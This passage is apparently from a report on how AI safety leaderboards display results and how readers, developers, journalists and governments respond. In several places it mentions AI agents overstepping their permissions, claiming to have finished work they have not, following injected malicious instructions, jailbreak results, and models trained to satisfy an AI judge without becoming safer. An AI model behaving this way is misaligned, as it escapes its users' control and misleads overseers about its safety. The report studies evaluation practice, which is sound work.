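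Colour could also mislead readers. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes experiments on wind forecasts in which some participants saw levels of confidence in red, yellow and green. People commonly associate those colours with danger, so the researchers asked separately how well the symbols conveyed uncertainty and how well they conveyed danger. On a safety leaderboard, a red mark meaning "we have little data on this model" could look like a warning that the model is dangerous.

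For a reader who will see only one line, words may work better than any of the four displays. The group could write: "A has the highest average, but there is about a 39% chance that B is really ahead of it. A overstepped its permissions in 76 of 200 tasks, and B in 34." The first sentence shows how uncertain the order is, and the second gives a difference the test did establish.

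## Choosing between ranks, scores, grades and pass marks

A leaderboard's maker can publish the same results as ranks, scores, grades, or passes and fails, and each form leaves out different information. The examples of grades and pass marks below come from AI safety, but the evidence on how people respond to them comes from colleges, hospitals, restaurants, schools and chart-reading experiments.

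A grade is a letter or word that stands for a range of scores. A pass mark is a fixed score that a model must reach, regardless of how other models do. In the three-model example, suppose the top grade starts at an average of 85, and the pass mark is 80 in every category.

| Form | Model A | Model B | Model C | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | How far apart the models are, and whether any of them is safe |
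| Score | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | Whether 85 is good enough |
| Grade | Top | Second | Second | Differences within a band |
| Pass mark | Fail | Pass | Fail | How far each model is from the mark |

A ranking always has a winner, however low the scores are. If all three models had scored 60 points lower in every category, A would still come first, with an average of 25.

A and B get different letter grades even though their scores differ by only half a point. If their true averages are 85.0 and 84.5, on 800 new prompts A would miss the top grade about half the time, and B would reach it about 35% of the time. The scores are just as noisy, but readers who see 85.0 and 84.5 can tell the results are close.

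Every model can fail a pass mark, as all three would here if it were 90 in every category. As with taking each model's minimum, a high score in one category can't make up for a low score in another. But results near the mark are still partly luck. If B's true scores equal its measured ones, it has about a one-in-five chance of failing a repeat of the test, mainly because its 83 is so close to the pass mark of 80. A and C would almost certainly fail again. Adding categories also makes the rule stricter. A model with a true score of 83 in each of ten categories would pass all ten only about 30% of the time.

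### What an ordered list does to choices

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has listed some colleges by rank and others alphabetically. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) uses this difference to study how rankings affect applications. When the magazine printed ranks, moving up one place increased applications to a college by one percentage point. The study's 2011 working paper reports that ranks had no effect when colleges were listed alphabetically, even though readers had the quality data and the method needed to work out the ranks.

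A safety leaderboard could therefore weaken the effect of tiny differences by listing models alphabetically and letting readers sort them. But readers might then overlook large differences too. Applicants had the information they needed to rank the colleges themselves, but apparently few did.

Printing a score beside the rank may not help much either. In *Reacting to Rankings*, Pope (2008) studied the same magazine's hospital lists, which give each hospital a rank and a quality score in each specialty. The data covered patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Moving up one place brought a hospital's specialty about 0.9% more non-emergency patients, and moving up one place among the ranked hospitals in the same state brought about 7% more.

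An improvement in a hospital could both raise its rank and attract patients, so Pope checked in three ways whether the rank itself had an effect. Rank had no significant effect on emergency patients, who rarely get to choose their hospital. The next year's rank, which the magazine hadn't yet published, had less than half the effect of the published one on patient numbers. And the effect of rank stayed about the same after Pope adjusted for the quality score. People seem to have responded to the rank itself, although the more informative score was printed next to it. The data don't distinguish the responses of patients from those of the doctors who referred them.

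They were responding mostly to reputation. The magazine described its score as one third reputation among doctors, one third death rates and one third other measures. In the 2000 edition, reputation alone explained 95% of the variation in scores, and death rates alone explained less than 1%. Reputation dominated despite the equal stated weights because it varied far more between hospitals than the other parts of the score did.

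The length of a list also affects how good a rank looks. Bocconi University describes research in which managers favoured an employee from a shorter list over one with the same relative position on a longer list, such as second out of 8 over fourth out of 16. The preference disappeared when the managers saw percentiles. By the same logic, second among the four models that FAR.AI tested would sound much better than 27th among the 54 on Gray Swan's chemical misuse test, though both are halfway down.

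### Boundaries and rounding

Readers also divide a ranked list into groups of their own. *The Top-Ten Effect* (Isaac and Schindler, 2014) found in six studies that people exaggerate the difference between neighbouring entries on either side of a boundary such as the top ten. Moving from 11th to 10th impresses them more than moving from 10th to 9th. *Getting on the Front Page* (Bowman and Bastedo, 2009) found that reaching the front page of the college rankings substantially improved a college's admissions figures the following year. The number of rows that fit on a leaderboard's first screen might have a similar effect.

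Restaurant ratings offer a cleaner test of how boundaries affect people's choices. The review site Yelp rounds each average to the nearest half star, so 3.74 appears as 3.5 stars and 3.76 as 4. Restaurants just above and just below the rounding point should be about equally good, so if bookings jump there, the display is probably the cause. *Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) used this method, called regression discontinuity, and found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. The study covered 328 restaurants and 148,000 reviews, according to a news article by Yang (2012). The chance of selling out at peak times rose from 13% at 3 stars to 34% at 3.5 stars.

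Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* also uses Yelp's rounding and estimates that an extra star raises revenue by 5–9%. The effect came entirely from independent restaurants, presumably because diners already knew what to expect from chains.

A grade boundary may still influence readers who have been warned that it is arbitrary. *Categorization of Continuous Attributes* argues that categories change people's preferences even when people know the categories carry little information. The research covers categories generated at random and categories imposed by a third party, as a leaderboard's grades are.

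The studies of colleges, hospitals and restaurants measured people's choices, not their beliefs, and choosing an AI model differs from those choices. A company can try several models before committing to one and switch when a better one appears. Many employees use whatever their employer has bought, so they have as little choice as Pope's emergency patients. Well-known models may be like restaurant chains. If so, a grade would matter more for a new developer than for OpenAI or Anthropic. Buyers may also care less about a model's safety than diners care about food. But users may depend more on a leaderboard than diners do on a grade, because diners can judge a meal and few users can check whether a model would resist an attack. The effects probably run in the same direction for AI, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentages.

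### League tables of schools and surgeons

Statisticians objected to public rankings long before AI leaderboards existed. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, examined British rankings of schools and American rankings of surgeons. For schools, they used the exam results of 21,654 students at 325 institutions, adjusted for the students' earlier results, and drew intervals for a random sample of 75 of these institutions.

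These intervals were shorter than ordinary 95% intervals, so that readers could test whether two schools differed by checking whether their intervals overlapped. When the standard errors are equal, each interval extends about 1.39 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. Even so, about two thirds of the possible pairs of schools had overlapping intervals and couldn't be told apart. A leaderboard maker who expects readers to compare intervals by eye could use the same method.

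The surgeons' ranking was even less reliable. New York State had published death rates after heart bypass operations for 87 named surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examined 17 of them and could confidently place only five in the upper or lower half of that group. In one year, 46% of the surgeons on the state's list had moved from one half to the other. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement inevitable when people with similar performance are ranked, though critics blamed the adjustment for illness.

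Publishing the results may also have changed the data. After the programme began, the share of patients whom hospitals reported as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Reporting more illness raises the expected number of deaths, which makes a surgeon's adjusted record look better.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter still saw a use for rankings as "screening instruments", which pick out institutions at the extremes for closer study. Similarly, a place near the bottom of an AI safety leaderboard could be a reason to investigate a model, but not enough to condemn it. In *Measuring success*, a later report for the British Academy, Foley and Goldstein (2012) found little good evidence about the effects of league tables and recommended printing prominent warnings beside them.

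An alternative to a full ranking is to flag only the results that differ clearly from the average, as New York did for hospitals. Pope summarises two studies of that scheme. One found that hospitals flagged as significantly worse than average lost patients, while those flagged as better gained none. The other found no change in the hospitals' shares of patients. The evidence that flags influence patients is therefore mixed, but flagging avoids implying that the 40th hospital is better than the 41st.

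### Bars that don't start at zero

When a leaderboard shows scores as bars, where the axis starts affects how large the differences look. If the axis starts at zero, Model A's bar is about 1% taller than Model C's. If it starts at 83.5, A's bar is three times as tall, because only 1.5 points of A's score and 0.5 of C's are visible.

*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that shortened axes made differences look larger even to PhD students. Without a warning, students in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant to this effect than those in the humanities. *To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which the differences still looked larger after researchers had explained the problem or marked the shortening with a break in the axis.

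Long and Kay's own experiment was more favourable to shortened axes. When people compared or estimated the gaps between bars showing monthly profits, shortening the axis didn't make their answers worse. Apparently, people can read a gap accurately and still overestimate its importance.

Shortened axes caused errors when people judged percentage changes, but only if the shortening reversed which change looked larger. Suppose one developer's safety score rises from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and another's rises from 30 to 40, a gain of 33%. On an axis that starts at 25, the first developer's bar slightly more than doubles, from 15 units to 35, while the second's triples, from 5 to 15, so the smaller percentage gain looks larger. With these scores, this reversal happens whenever the axis starts between 20 and 30.

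Starting every axis at zero avoids this mistake but can hide a difference that matters. A rise from 98% to 99% safe responses halves the number of failures but is barely visible on a full-length bar. Showing failures instead solves the problem, because a bar for 2% is twice as long as a bar for 1%. A later correction may also help some readers, since people misled by a graph don't necessarily stay misled, according to Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022).

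### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute combines scores with letter grades in its AI Safety Index, which assesses companies rather than models. The Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then give each company letter grades in the domains that match their expertise. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, and so on down to 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the domains.

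| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
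| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) | – |

In the winter edition, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0.36 apart and both received a C+, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.04 apart and received different grades. Readers who saw only the letters would have thought the second pair was further apart, when the gap between the first pair was nine times as large.

The boundaries had a similar effect on changes over time. OpenAI dropped a grade in the summer after its score fell by 0.03, and the scorecard showed a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither company got an arrow because neither score crossed a boundary. If all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in all six domains, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have kept it at C+.

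The grades also depend on how the institute turns scores back into letters. The published results fit a rule that always rounds down, so a company needs 2.7 for a B− and 0.7 for a D−. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given six of the nine companies a better grade in the summer. Anthropic would have received a B−, OpenAI would have kept its C+, and one company, Mistral, would have failed instead of three. Rounding down is legitimate, since a grade then means that a company has fully reached a standard, but it is partly responsible for one of the institute's main findings, that "three companies receive failing grades".

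Small changes between editions are also hard to interpret because the indicators and reviewers can change. In the summer, the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, while two reviewers left the panel and one joined. These changes could easily explain OpenAI's fall of 0.03. The falls of more than half a point for xAI and DeepSeek are harder to explain that way, although xAI also didn't return the survey, which it had returned before.

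The institute has good reasons for much of the design. It grades against absolute standards, so even the best company can get a poor grade. A ranking would have shown that Anthropic came first, but not that the panel gave it only a C+. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. It also aims to make the results accessible to the general public, and letter grades are familiar to almost everyone who has been to school.

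The institute acknowledges that its panel can't easily distinguish a company with weak safety practices from one that says little about them, because the evidence is mostly public. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it accepts that letting experts choose what to emphasize makes the grades less consistent.

The institute behind the AI Safety Index keeps individual grades confidential, which protects reviewers from pressure, but the scorecard doesn't show how much they disagreed. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone. Some indicators measure policy positions more than safety practices, such as whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The index also uses results from HELM and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, so when a company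 does well on both the index and one of those leaderboards, they agree partly because they share data.

### EuroSafeAI's bands and FAR.AI's dollars

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) gives models an A for an overall score of 80 or more, a B for 65 to 79, a C for 50 to 64 and a D for anything lower. These bands don't separate the models much. Of the 17 models listed, one gets an A, fifteen a B and one a C. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 81 and is rated "Excellent", while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 79 and is rated only "Good", the same as DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which scores 65.

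The overall grade also hides weak results. DeepSeek V4 Flash gets a B with category scores of 48, 96 and 68, although 48 by itself would be a D, or "Poor". In the first category, four models score below 50 and only two reach 65. The list has grades but no pass mark, although the word "certificate" suggests that models have to pass something.

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the attacker's cost in dollars, a unit that is also meaningful outside the leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines this as the cost of finding a reusable method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Across all the areas tested, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can see that the difference is more than 240-fold, and can compare the amounts with the budget of a particular attacker, such as a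 well-funded group for which $14,000 isn't much.

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound because FAR.AI found no such method for those two models, so it doesn't show which is stronger. All the dollar estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker might spend less. They measure how hard it is to get help from a model, not the harm somebody could do with it.

FAR.AI published a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, alongside the leaderboard. It lists attacks that a leading model should be able to withstand using only defences that other developers already run. Failing is therefore strong evidence of a fixable weakness. Passing is weaker evidence of security because FAR.AI tests only some attacks, and it warns that a pass doesn't certify a model as secure. Because the standard is based on current practice, developers can't easily call it unrealistic,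 but the pass mark would be low if the whole industry had poor defences.

### Which form suits which question

Someone choosing between two acceptable models needs to know how much safer one is than the other. Scores show this best when published with the margin of error on the difference. A rank is more useful to a regulator who has 50 models to check and time to investigate only five, since it gives a reasonable place to start. Grades suit a general audience that will remember only one symbol. The leaderboard's maker should print the score beside the grade and mark the grade as borderline if the score's confidence interval crosses a boundary, as Model A's does at 85.

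To decide whether any of the models is good enough to use, a buyer or regulator should set a pass mark before seeing the results. A hospital that wants an agent to update patient records might require it to keep to permitted actions in 99% of tasks. Models A, B and C scored 62, 83 and 84, so the hospital shouldn't use any of them for that job, even the one at the top of the leaderboard.

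## How developers, journalists and policymakers use leaderboards

A hospital uses a leaderboard carefully if it sets a pass mark before looking at the ranking. How other readers use leaderboards is much less clear. The evidence comes from news reports, official documents and interviews with small groups. Nearly all of it concerns AI leaderboards, but more often ones that rank models by ability or popularity than by safety.

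Interviews show how people say they use leaderboards, while articles that repeat a model's rank and products that choose models by their leaderboard results are direct evidence of use. Neither kind of evidence shows what the same people would have done without the leaderboard, so most claims about its influence are still assumptions.

### Choosing a model

In June 2026, The Next Web described Arena's leaderboard as "the de facto scorecard for frontier AI models". Yet when Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers who use language models in their work for *The Trust Paradox*, five had known little or nothing about language model leaderboards.

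| What participants described | Number out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Preferring vote leaderboards to fixed tests | 8 |
| Choosing models on the advice of peers | 7 |
| Believing that developers can game fixed tests | 7 |
| Choosing models partly on cost | 5 |
| Knowing little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand | 5 |
| Using a leaderboard to narrow the choice | 3 |
| Feeling pressure to compare their work with the top models | 3 |

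Only three of the eight people in the paper described using a leaderboard as a filter, and five barely knew about leaderboards. Those five can't have gone on using them, which conflicts with the paper's central finding, the paradox that all eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as rough guides. Perhaps those who already knew about leaderboards used them and the others didn't.

The unanimous preference for vote leaderboards should also be interpreted cautiously. Sadeghi, who conducted the interviews, showed participants examples of both kinds, so newcomers could form an opinion on the spot. Vote leaderboards can still be a poor source on safety, even though votes are easier to understand than test scores. One participant said, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%."

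The sample is also tiny. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one university's computer science department and through participants' contacts. Even if the sample were random, three out of eight would be compatible with a true share from 9% to 76%, and eight out of eight with a share as low as 63%. The researchers don't claim that their results generalise.

The interviews show how researchers may have to take a leaderboard into account even if they don't believe it. All three participants in natural language processing said that reviewers expect papers to include comparisons with the best-known models. One had been asked why a study didn't use a larger model, which the researcher couldn't afford to run. The participants in human-computer interaction and those in the study's combined "Systems/Privacy" group reported no such pressure.

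Reliance on peers is harder to interpret, because a colleague who recommends a model may have found it on a leaderboard. One participant estimated that 90% of choices were based on recommendations, and several waited for others to try a new model before using it. Leaderboards may have influenced some of these choices indirectly, but the interviews can't show how often this happens.

In a larger study, *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Participants generally took benchmarks as a sign of how models compared with each other. Academics thought public benchmarks were suitable for tracking research progress, but people in product and policy jobs often found them inadequate for real decisions because the tests had unclear goals or didn't resemble actual use. Sadeghi's participants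 were all academics, so their habits may not reflect how companies choose models.

Both studies depend on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Pope's study of hospitals used records of where patients went. No equally good study seems to exist for AI models, only scattered examples of real choices.

In spring 2025, Willison, who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet every day, wrote of being suspicious of Arena because the model rarely reached the top ten. It was 20th at the time. Willison, an experienced user, evidently trusted that experience over the votes of thousands of strangers.

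Software can also act on votes directly. In February 2026 Arena released Max, a "router" that uses more than 5 million votes to predict which model will best answer each question, then sends the question to that model. Users don't have to look at a ranking, and any doubts they have about voters' taste in answers don't affect the choice of model unless they stop using Max. Because Max chooses separately for each prompt, it avoids the mistake of treating the overall leader as best for everything, but it still relies on voters' preferences.

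Price probably affects many decisions, but most rankings leave it out of the score. Seven of the eight participants in *The Trust Paradox* wanted leaderboards to show costs, more than asked for any other missing feature. In the September digest of Arena's rankings carried by 凤凰网科技, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by two points but cost twice as much, at $10 rather than $5 per million input tokens and $50 rather than $25 per million output tokens. A buyer who saw only the ranks would choose Fable 5, but might reconsider after seeing the prices.

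Safety barely comes up in these accounts. The Systems/Privacy researchers asked for tests of how well models resist attack, and some participants wanted to know how often models fail or invent content. None of the findings describes anyone choosing a model because of its safety rank.

### How ranked companies respond

Developers are also the subjects of leaderboards and can change their models or conduct in response. Sociologists call this reactivity. Espeland and Sauder (2007) developed the idea in *Rankings and Reactivity*, a study of how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News* rankings.

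"Rankings and Reactivity", a study of US law school rankings, describes two mechanisms by which rankings change the schools they measure. The first is self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a small and perhaps accidental difference in rank attracts better students and more money to one school, until it really is better. The second is commensuration, which means putting unlike things on a single scale, so that a school with an unusual mission looks like a weaker version of every other school. Law schools moved money towards whatever the ranking counted, and staff jobs changed to match. Some schools also gamed the figures, for example by moving students with weaker test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking ignored.

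The AI leaderboard Arena shows the leading models to users more often, which gives their developers more data and could help them stay ahead. Companies can also test versions of a model privately and keep the one that voters like best, as Singh and colleagues documented. Meta went further with Llama 4 Maverick and entered a version that it had customised for voters and didn't release.

Arena itself now helps developers optimise for its votes. In October 2026 it described a way to train image generators on 5 million of its pairwise votes, combined with explicit rules for a good image. The training moved FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. In November its researchers reported a gain of 50 points from another method, in which agents try out the applications a model builds and reward the ones that work. A 50-point difference is the difference between winning half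 the votes and winning 57%, by Arena's formula.

Training a model on users' votes is fine if users want what they vote for. A model that produces images people prefer, or applications that work, is a better product. The same approach would be riskier on a safety leaderboard scored by an AI judge. Training on the judge's verdicts would teach a model to avoid the failures the judge detects. The model's score would rise whether it became safer or only got better at failing in ways the judge misses.

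In the three-model example, Model A gave 680 safe responses and Model C gave 672, so C would need nine more to take first place. C failed 50 honesty prompts. If those prompts were public, its developer could train it on nine of them, and that could be enough. A reader who saw C rise from third to first would naturally conclude that it had become safer overall, even though only its answers to nine known questions had changed.

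Leaderboard makers change their tests in response. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, which ranks models by ability, partly to prevent gaming. It gave more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private, and added one of its own, in which models work through simulated office projects with thousands of source files. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models' scores had become too high to tell them apart.

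Keeping test questions private makes it hard to train a model on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. When an index is revised, scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis had put off changes to keep its index stable during a run of major launches, then decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for the next full version.

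The clearest sign that companies react to safety leaderboards is in what they disclose. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the Future of Life Institute's press release for its winter AI Safety Index, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. The index may not have been the only reason they answered.

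The institute wants companies to respond to its grades, so it gives each one recommendations for improving both its practices and its scores. The grades rest mostly on public evidence, so a company could get a better one without becoming safer if it writes down and publishes a procedure it already follows. The rise in reported heart failure at New York's hospitals may have had a similar cause. Publishing the procedure still has some value, because outsiders can then check whether the company follows it.

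Companies also advertise comparative safety results. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described the model as harder to trick with prompt injection (planted instructions like those in the three-model example) than any other frontier model, based on a test that Gray Swan had developed and run. This is better than most advertising because the claim is narrow and an outside company produced the result, but Anthropic could choose which comparison to announce. Companies also have an incentive to train models specifically to climb safety leaderboards. Evidence from vote leaderboards makes it plausible that they do, but nobody seems to have documented a case.

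### What news reports pass on

The press covered Arena's Alignment Index together with the funding that Arena announced the same day. Three short reports from the following day show how much of the index this coverage included: IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from a Chinese technology site; 杨's *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (2026), from the business site DoNews; and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, from a site for hedge fund investors. The table compares them with the Future of Life Institute's press release and the September digest of Arena's vote rankings.

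| Text | Ranks | Scores | Uncertainty | Results by category | What the leaderboard measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT之家, Alignment Index | Two exact places | None | None | None | Three kinds of failure |
| 杨, Alignment Index | None | None | None | None | Three kinds of failure |
| *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, Alignment Index | None | None | None | None | One general phrase |
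| Cumming, AI Safety Index | Two groups of companies | None | None | A few, in words | Six areas of company practice |
| 凤凰网科技, votes | Yes | Yes | A ± value | Separate leaderboards | Users' preferences |

The table covers only five texts, one of them a press release, so it can't show what journalists usually do. The texts do contain some instructive mistakes and near-mistakes.

IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the Alignment Index, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena's summary names Opus 5.5 as one of the highest-scoring models. Both descriptions are accurate, but Opus 5.5 looks weaker when described as "sixth" than as "among the highest-scoring". The article didn't mention that the index covers 27 models, so readers couldn't tell whether ninth was in the top third or close to last. Without scores, they also couldn't tell whether the models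 ranked above Opus 5.5 had a clear lead or one that another sample of sessions might reverse.

Two of the reports explained that an agent fails on the index if it does something nobody asked for, attributes a statement or fact to the wrong source, or claims to have finished work that it hasn't. A reader who knows this is unlikely to mistake the index for a test of whether models help to build weapons. The hedge fund site instead described the index as measuring how AI can deviate from "human values". Arena's introduction uses the phrase "human intent", which is a lower standard because an agent can meet it by helping a fraudster as instructed.

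None of the three reports mentioned that AI judges grade the sessions. Both Chinese reports described Arena as a site where the public compares models, then added that its leaderboards now had an alignment category. Readers could reasonably have concluded that users vote on alignment too.

Arena's funding announcement was also paraphrased in different ways. Arena argued that fixed tests stop working. IT之家 wrote that this happens once a model discovers that it is being tested, while 杨 wrote that it happens once models have adapted to the test. Keeping the questions private helps only with the second problem.

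The press release for the AI Safety Index divides the companies into "top performers" (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and "stragglers" (the other five). This is a fair summary of the winter scores, since the 0.91-point gap between third and fourth place was the widest between any two neighbours, and it is arguably more informative than a ranking from one to eight. Another weakness of the release, though, is that it gives no grades, so a journalist who relied on it wouldn't learn that the best of the "top performers" got a C+.

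The claim in its headline that these companies "widen the gap" also makes it sound as though they were improving. In the next edition, the average gap between the same two groups did grow, from 1.28 points to 1.48, but the leaders' average fell slightly, from 2.35 to 2.32. The gap grew because the others fell further, even though one of them, Meta, improved.

The September digest is the most careful of the five. It explained that Arena's rankings reflect subjective preference, not ability, that scores from different leaderboards aren't comparable, and that differences within the margin of error count as ties. It also described the two-point gap at the top as close. Yet its headline celebrated an Alibaba model's arrival in the top three for video, and it reported that GLM-5.3 had dropped five places to 20th and Qwen3.8 Max two places to 22nd. Kimi K3, in 12th, was only seven points ahead of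 GLM-5.3, which corresponds to winning 51% of votes between the two. When scores are this close, a change of very few points can move a model several places.

IT之家 wrote both the digest and the October report, which gave ranks but no scores, so ignorance of uncertainty can't explain the difference. Arena prints the margin of error beside each score on its text leaderboard, where the digest's writer could copy it, but its short summary of the Alignment Index contains no scores. Reporters may just repeat what they are given. That is a guess from two articles, and a funding story has less room for statistics than a weekly ranking. If the guess is right, a leaderboard's maker could improve the accuracy of coverage more by putting the margin of error in the announcement than by explaining it on a separate methods page.

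### What governments do with comparisons

Governments use comparative results in at least three ways. They publish their own comparisons and write benchmarks into rules, and one government runs a leaderboard.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

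The differences were too large for any plausible margin of error to explain, and CAISI reported each kind of failure separately instead of combining them into a single score. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, then said the results demonstrated why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and short-sighted, but CAISI had tested only one foreign company, DeepSeek. The results were good evidence about DeepSeek's safeguards at that time, but they couldn't show how models from France, South Korea or other Chinese companies would behave.

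A government official who wanted a different conclusion could have cited EuroSafeAI's certificate, which rates DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale "Good", the same as Claude Opus 4.6. The certificate covers a later model and uses different tests, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But quoting only the overall verdicts would leave policymakers with incompatible beliefs about DeepSeek.

The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks and evaluations of a model's capabilities among the criteria for deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk, a classification that brings extra duties for its developer. These benchmarks and evaluations are used to judge how powerful a model is, not whether it is safer than a rival.

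The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a safety comparison. It lets developers do less work on a particular risk if they can show that a new model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model that has already had a full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must not exceed the reference model's score on any relevant benchmark of dangerous capabilities by more than a negligible margin of error, so a good result on one test can't make up for a bad one on another, as it could in an average. The developer also has to consider whether known differences between the two models could increase the risk.

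*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings. The problems include poor documentation, failure to separate signal from noise, gaming, weak construct validity, and incentives that reward high scores over useful measurements. The EU's rules can still be reasonable despite these problems, because regulators need some way to decide which models to examine and the alternatives have problems too. But the findings are a reason to let a benchmark trigger an examination without letting it settle the outcome.

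### compar:IA, a government leaderboard

The French government has run its own site for comparing models, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), since October 2024. As on Arena, visitors cast pairwise votes, but they can also react to individual messages. The site then reveals the two models' names, with a description of each and an estimate of the energy used. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes and offered 104 models.

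The main purpose was to gather data in French, which most training data for language models lacks. About 89% of the prompts are in French. A leaderboard built with PEReN, a French government centre of digital expertise, followed in November 2025. It uses the Bradley–Terry method and changes weekly as new votes arrive.

Termignon and colleagues are unusually modest about the leaderboard, calling its positions "indicative rather than definitive" and its role "exploratory and educational, not a formal benchmark". They explain that the ranking depends on what people ask and who chooses to take part. About 32% of the prompts concern natural science, technology or education, probably because schools use the site heavily, and only about 3% concern health. About 30% of Arena's prompts concern programming, so the same models would face a different test there.

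The mix of voters on compar:IA could soon change because Pix, a French platform for teaching and certifying digital skills, has added the site to its AI course. More than 1.5 million students should use compar:IA through the course in 2026. If one in six of them cast a single vote, they would double the total number of votes. Models that teenagers like could then rise in the government's published ranking without any change to the models themselves.

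The leaderboard may also work against one of the site's aims. Termignon and colleagues want side-by-side answers to challenge the idea that a few dominant models define the state of the art, but students may remember which model ranked first more easily than how the answers differed.

Part of the project's background is that models often have weaker safeguards in languages other than English, but the leaderboard doesn't test safety. A French reader who takes first place as an official judgement that a model is safe in French would be relying on votes about which model gave the better answer. A government's name on the page might encourage that mistake, and only people who read the paper would see its warning. Nobody appears to have asked visitors what they conclude from the ranking.

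### Distrust and shortlists

Interviews support the claim that experienced readers discount leaderboards, which some people cite to argue that leaderboards do little harm. Seven of Sadeghi's eight participants believed that companies can game fixed tests, and several waited for others to try a new model or tested it themselves. Participants in product and policy jobs described similar limits of benchmarks to Hardy and colleagues.

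But people often discount a ranking only after they have used it to choose which models to consider. One of Sadeghi's participants described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space". Somebody who picks ten models from a leaderboard and tests them thoroughly still relies on the ranking to rule out the rest. In spring 2025, such a shortlist from Arena would have left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Willison preferred to every model above it. Even a top-20 shortlist that summer would have missed the Claude models that did so well at data processing in Jung and colleagues' analysis.

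The same thing could happen with safety. Suppose a company distrusts the half-point gaps between Models A, B and C but has time to test only two of them, so it tests the top two and leaves out C. Given the size of the errors, C has nearly a one-in-five chance of having the highest true average of the three. If the company cares mainly about whether a model refuses harmful requests, C was the best candidate.

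The effect on headlines looks weaker, at least in the small sample above. All three reports on the Alignment Index led with Arena's funding, and two didn't mention any model's rank. Only the weekly digest, which was about the rankings, put ranks in its headline. A new safety leaderboard may find it harder to get its results reported than to stop reporters from exaggerating them.

Shortlists are therefore the stronger reason for concern. A company can reduce the risk with little extra work. It can choose candidates by their results in the category it cares about, include any model whose score is within the margin of error of the last model on the shortlist, and add one or two models that the leaderboard hasn't tested.

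## Testing a display on readers before publishing it

For several hundred dollars, a leaderboard's maker can show a draft to a couple of hundred people and ask what they conclude from the ranking. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a safety leaderboard, so the methods below come from experiments on charts, AI assistants and product labels.

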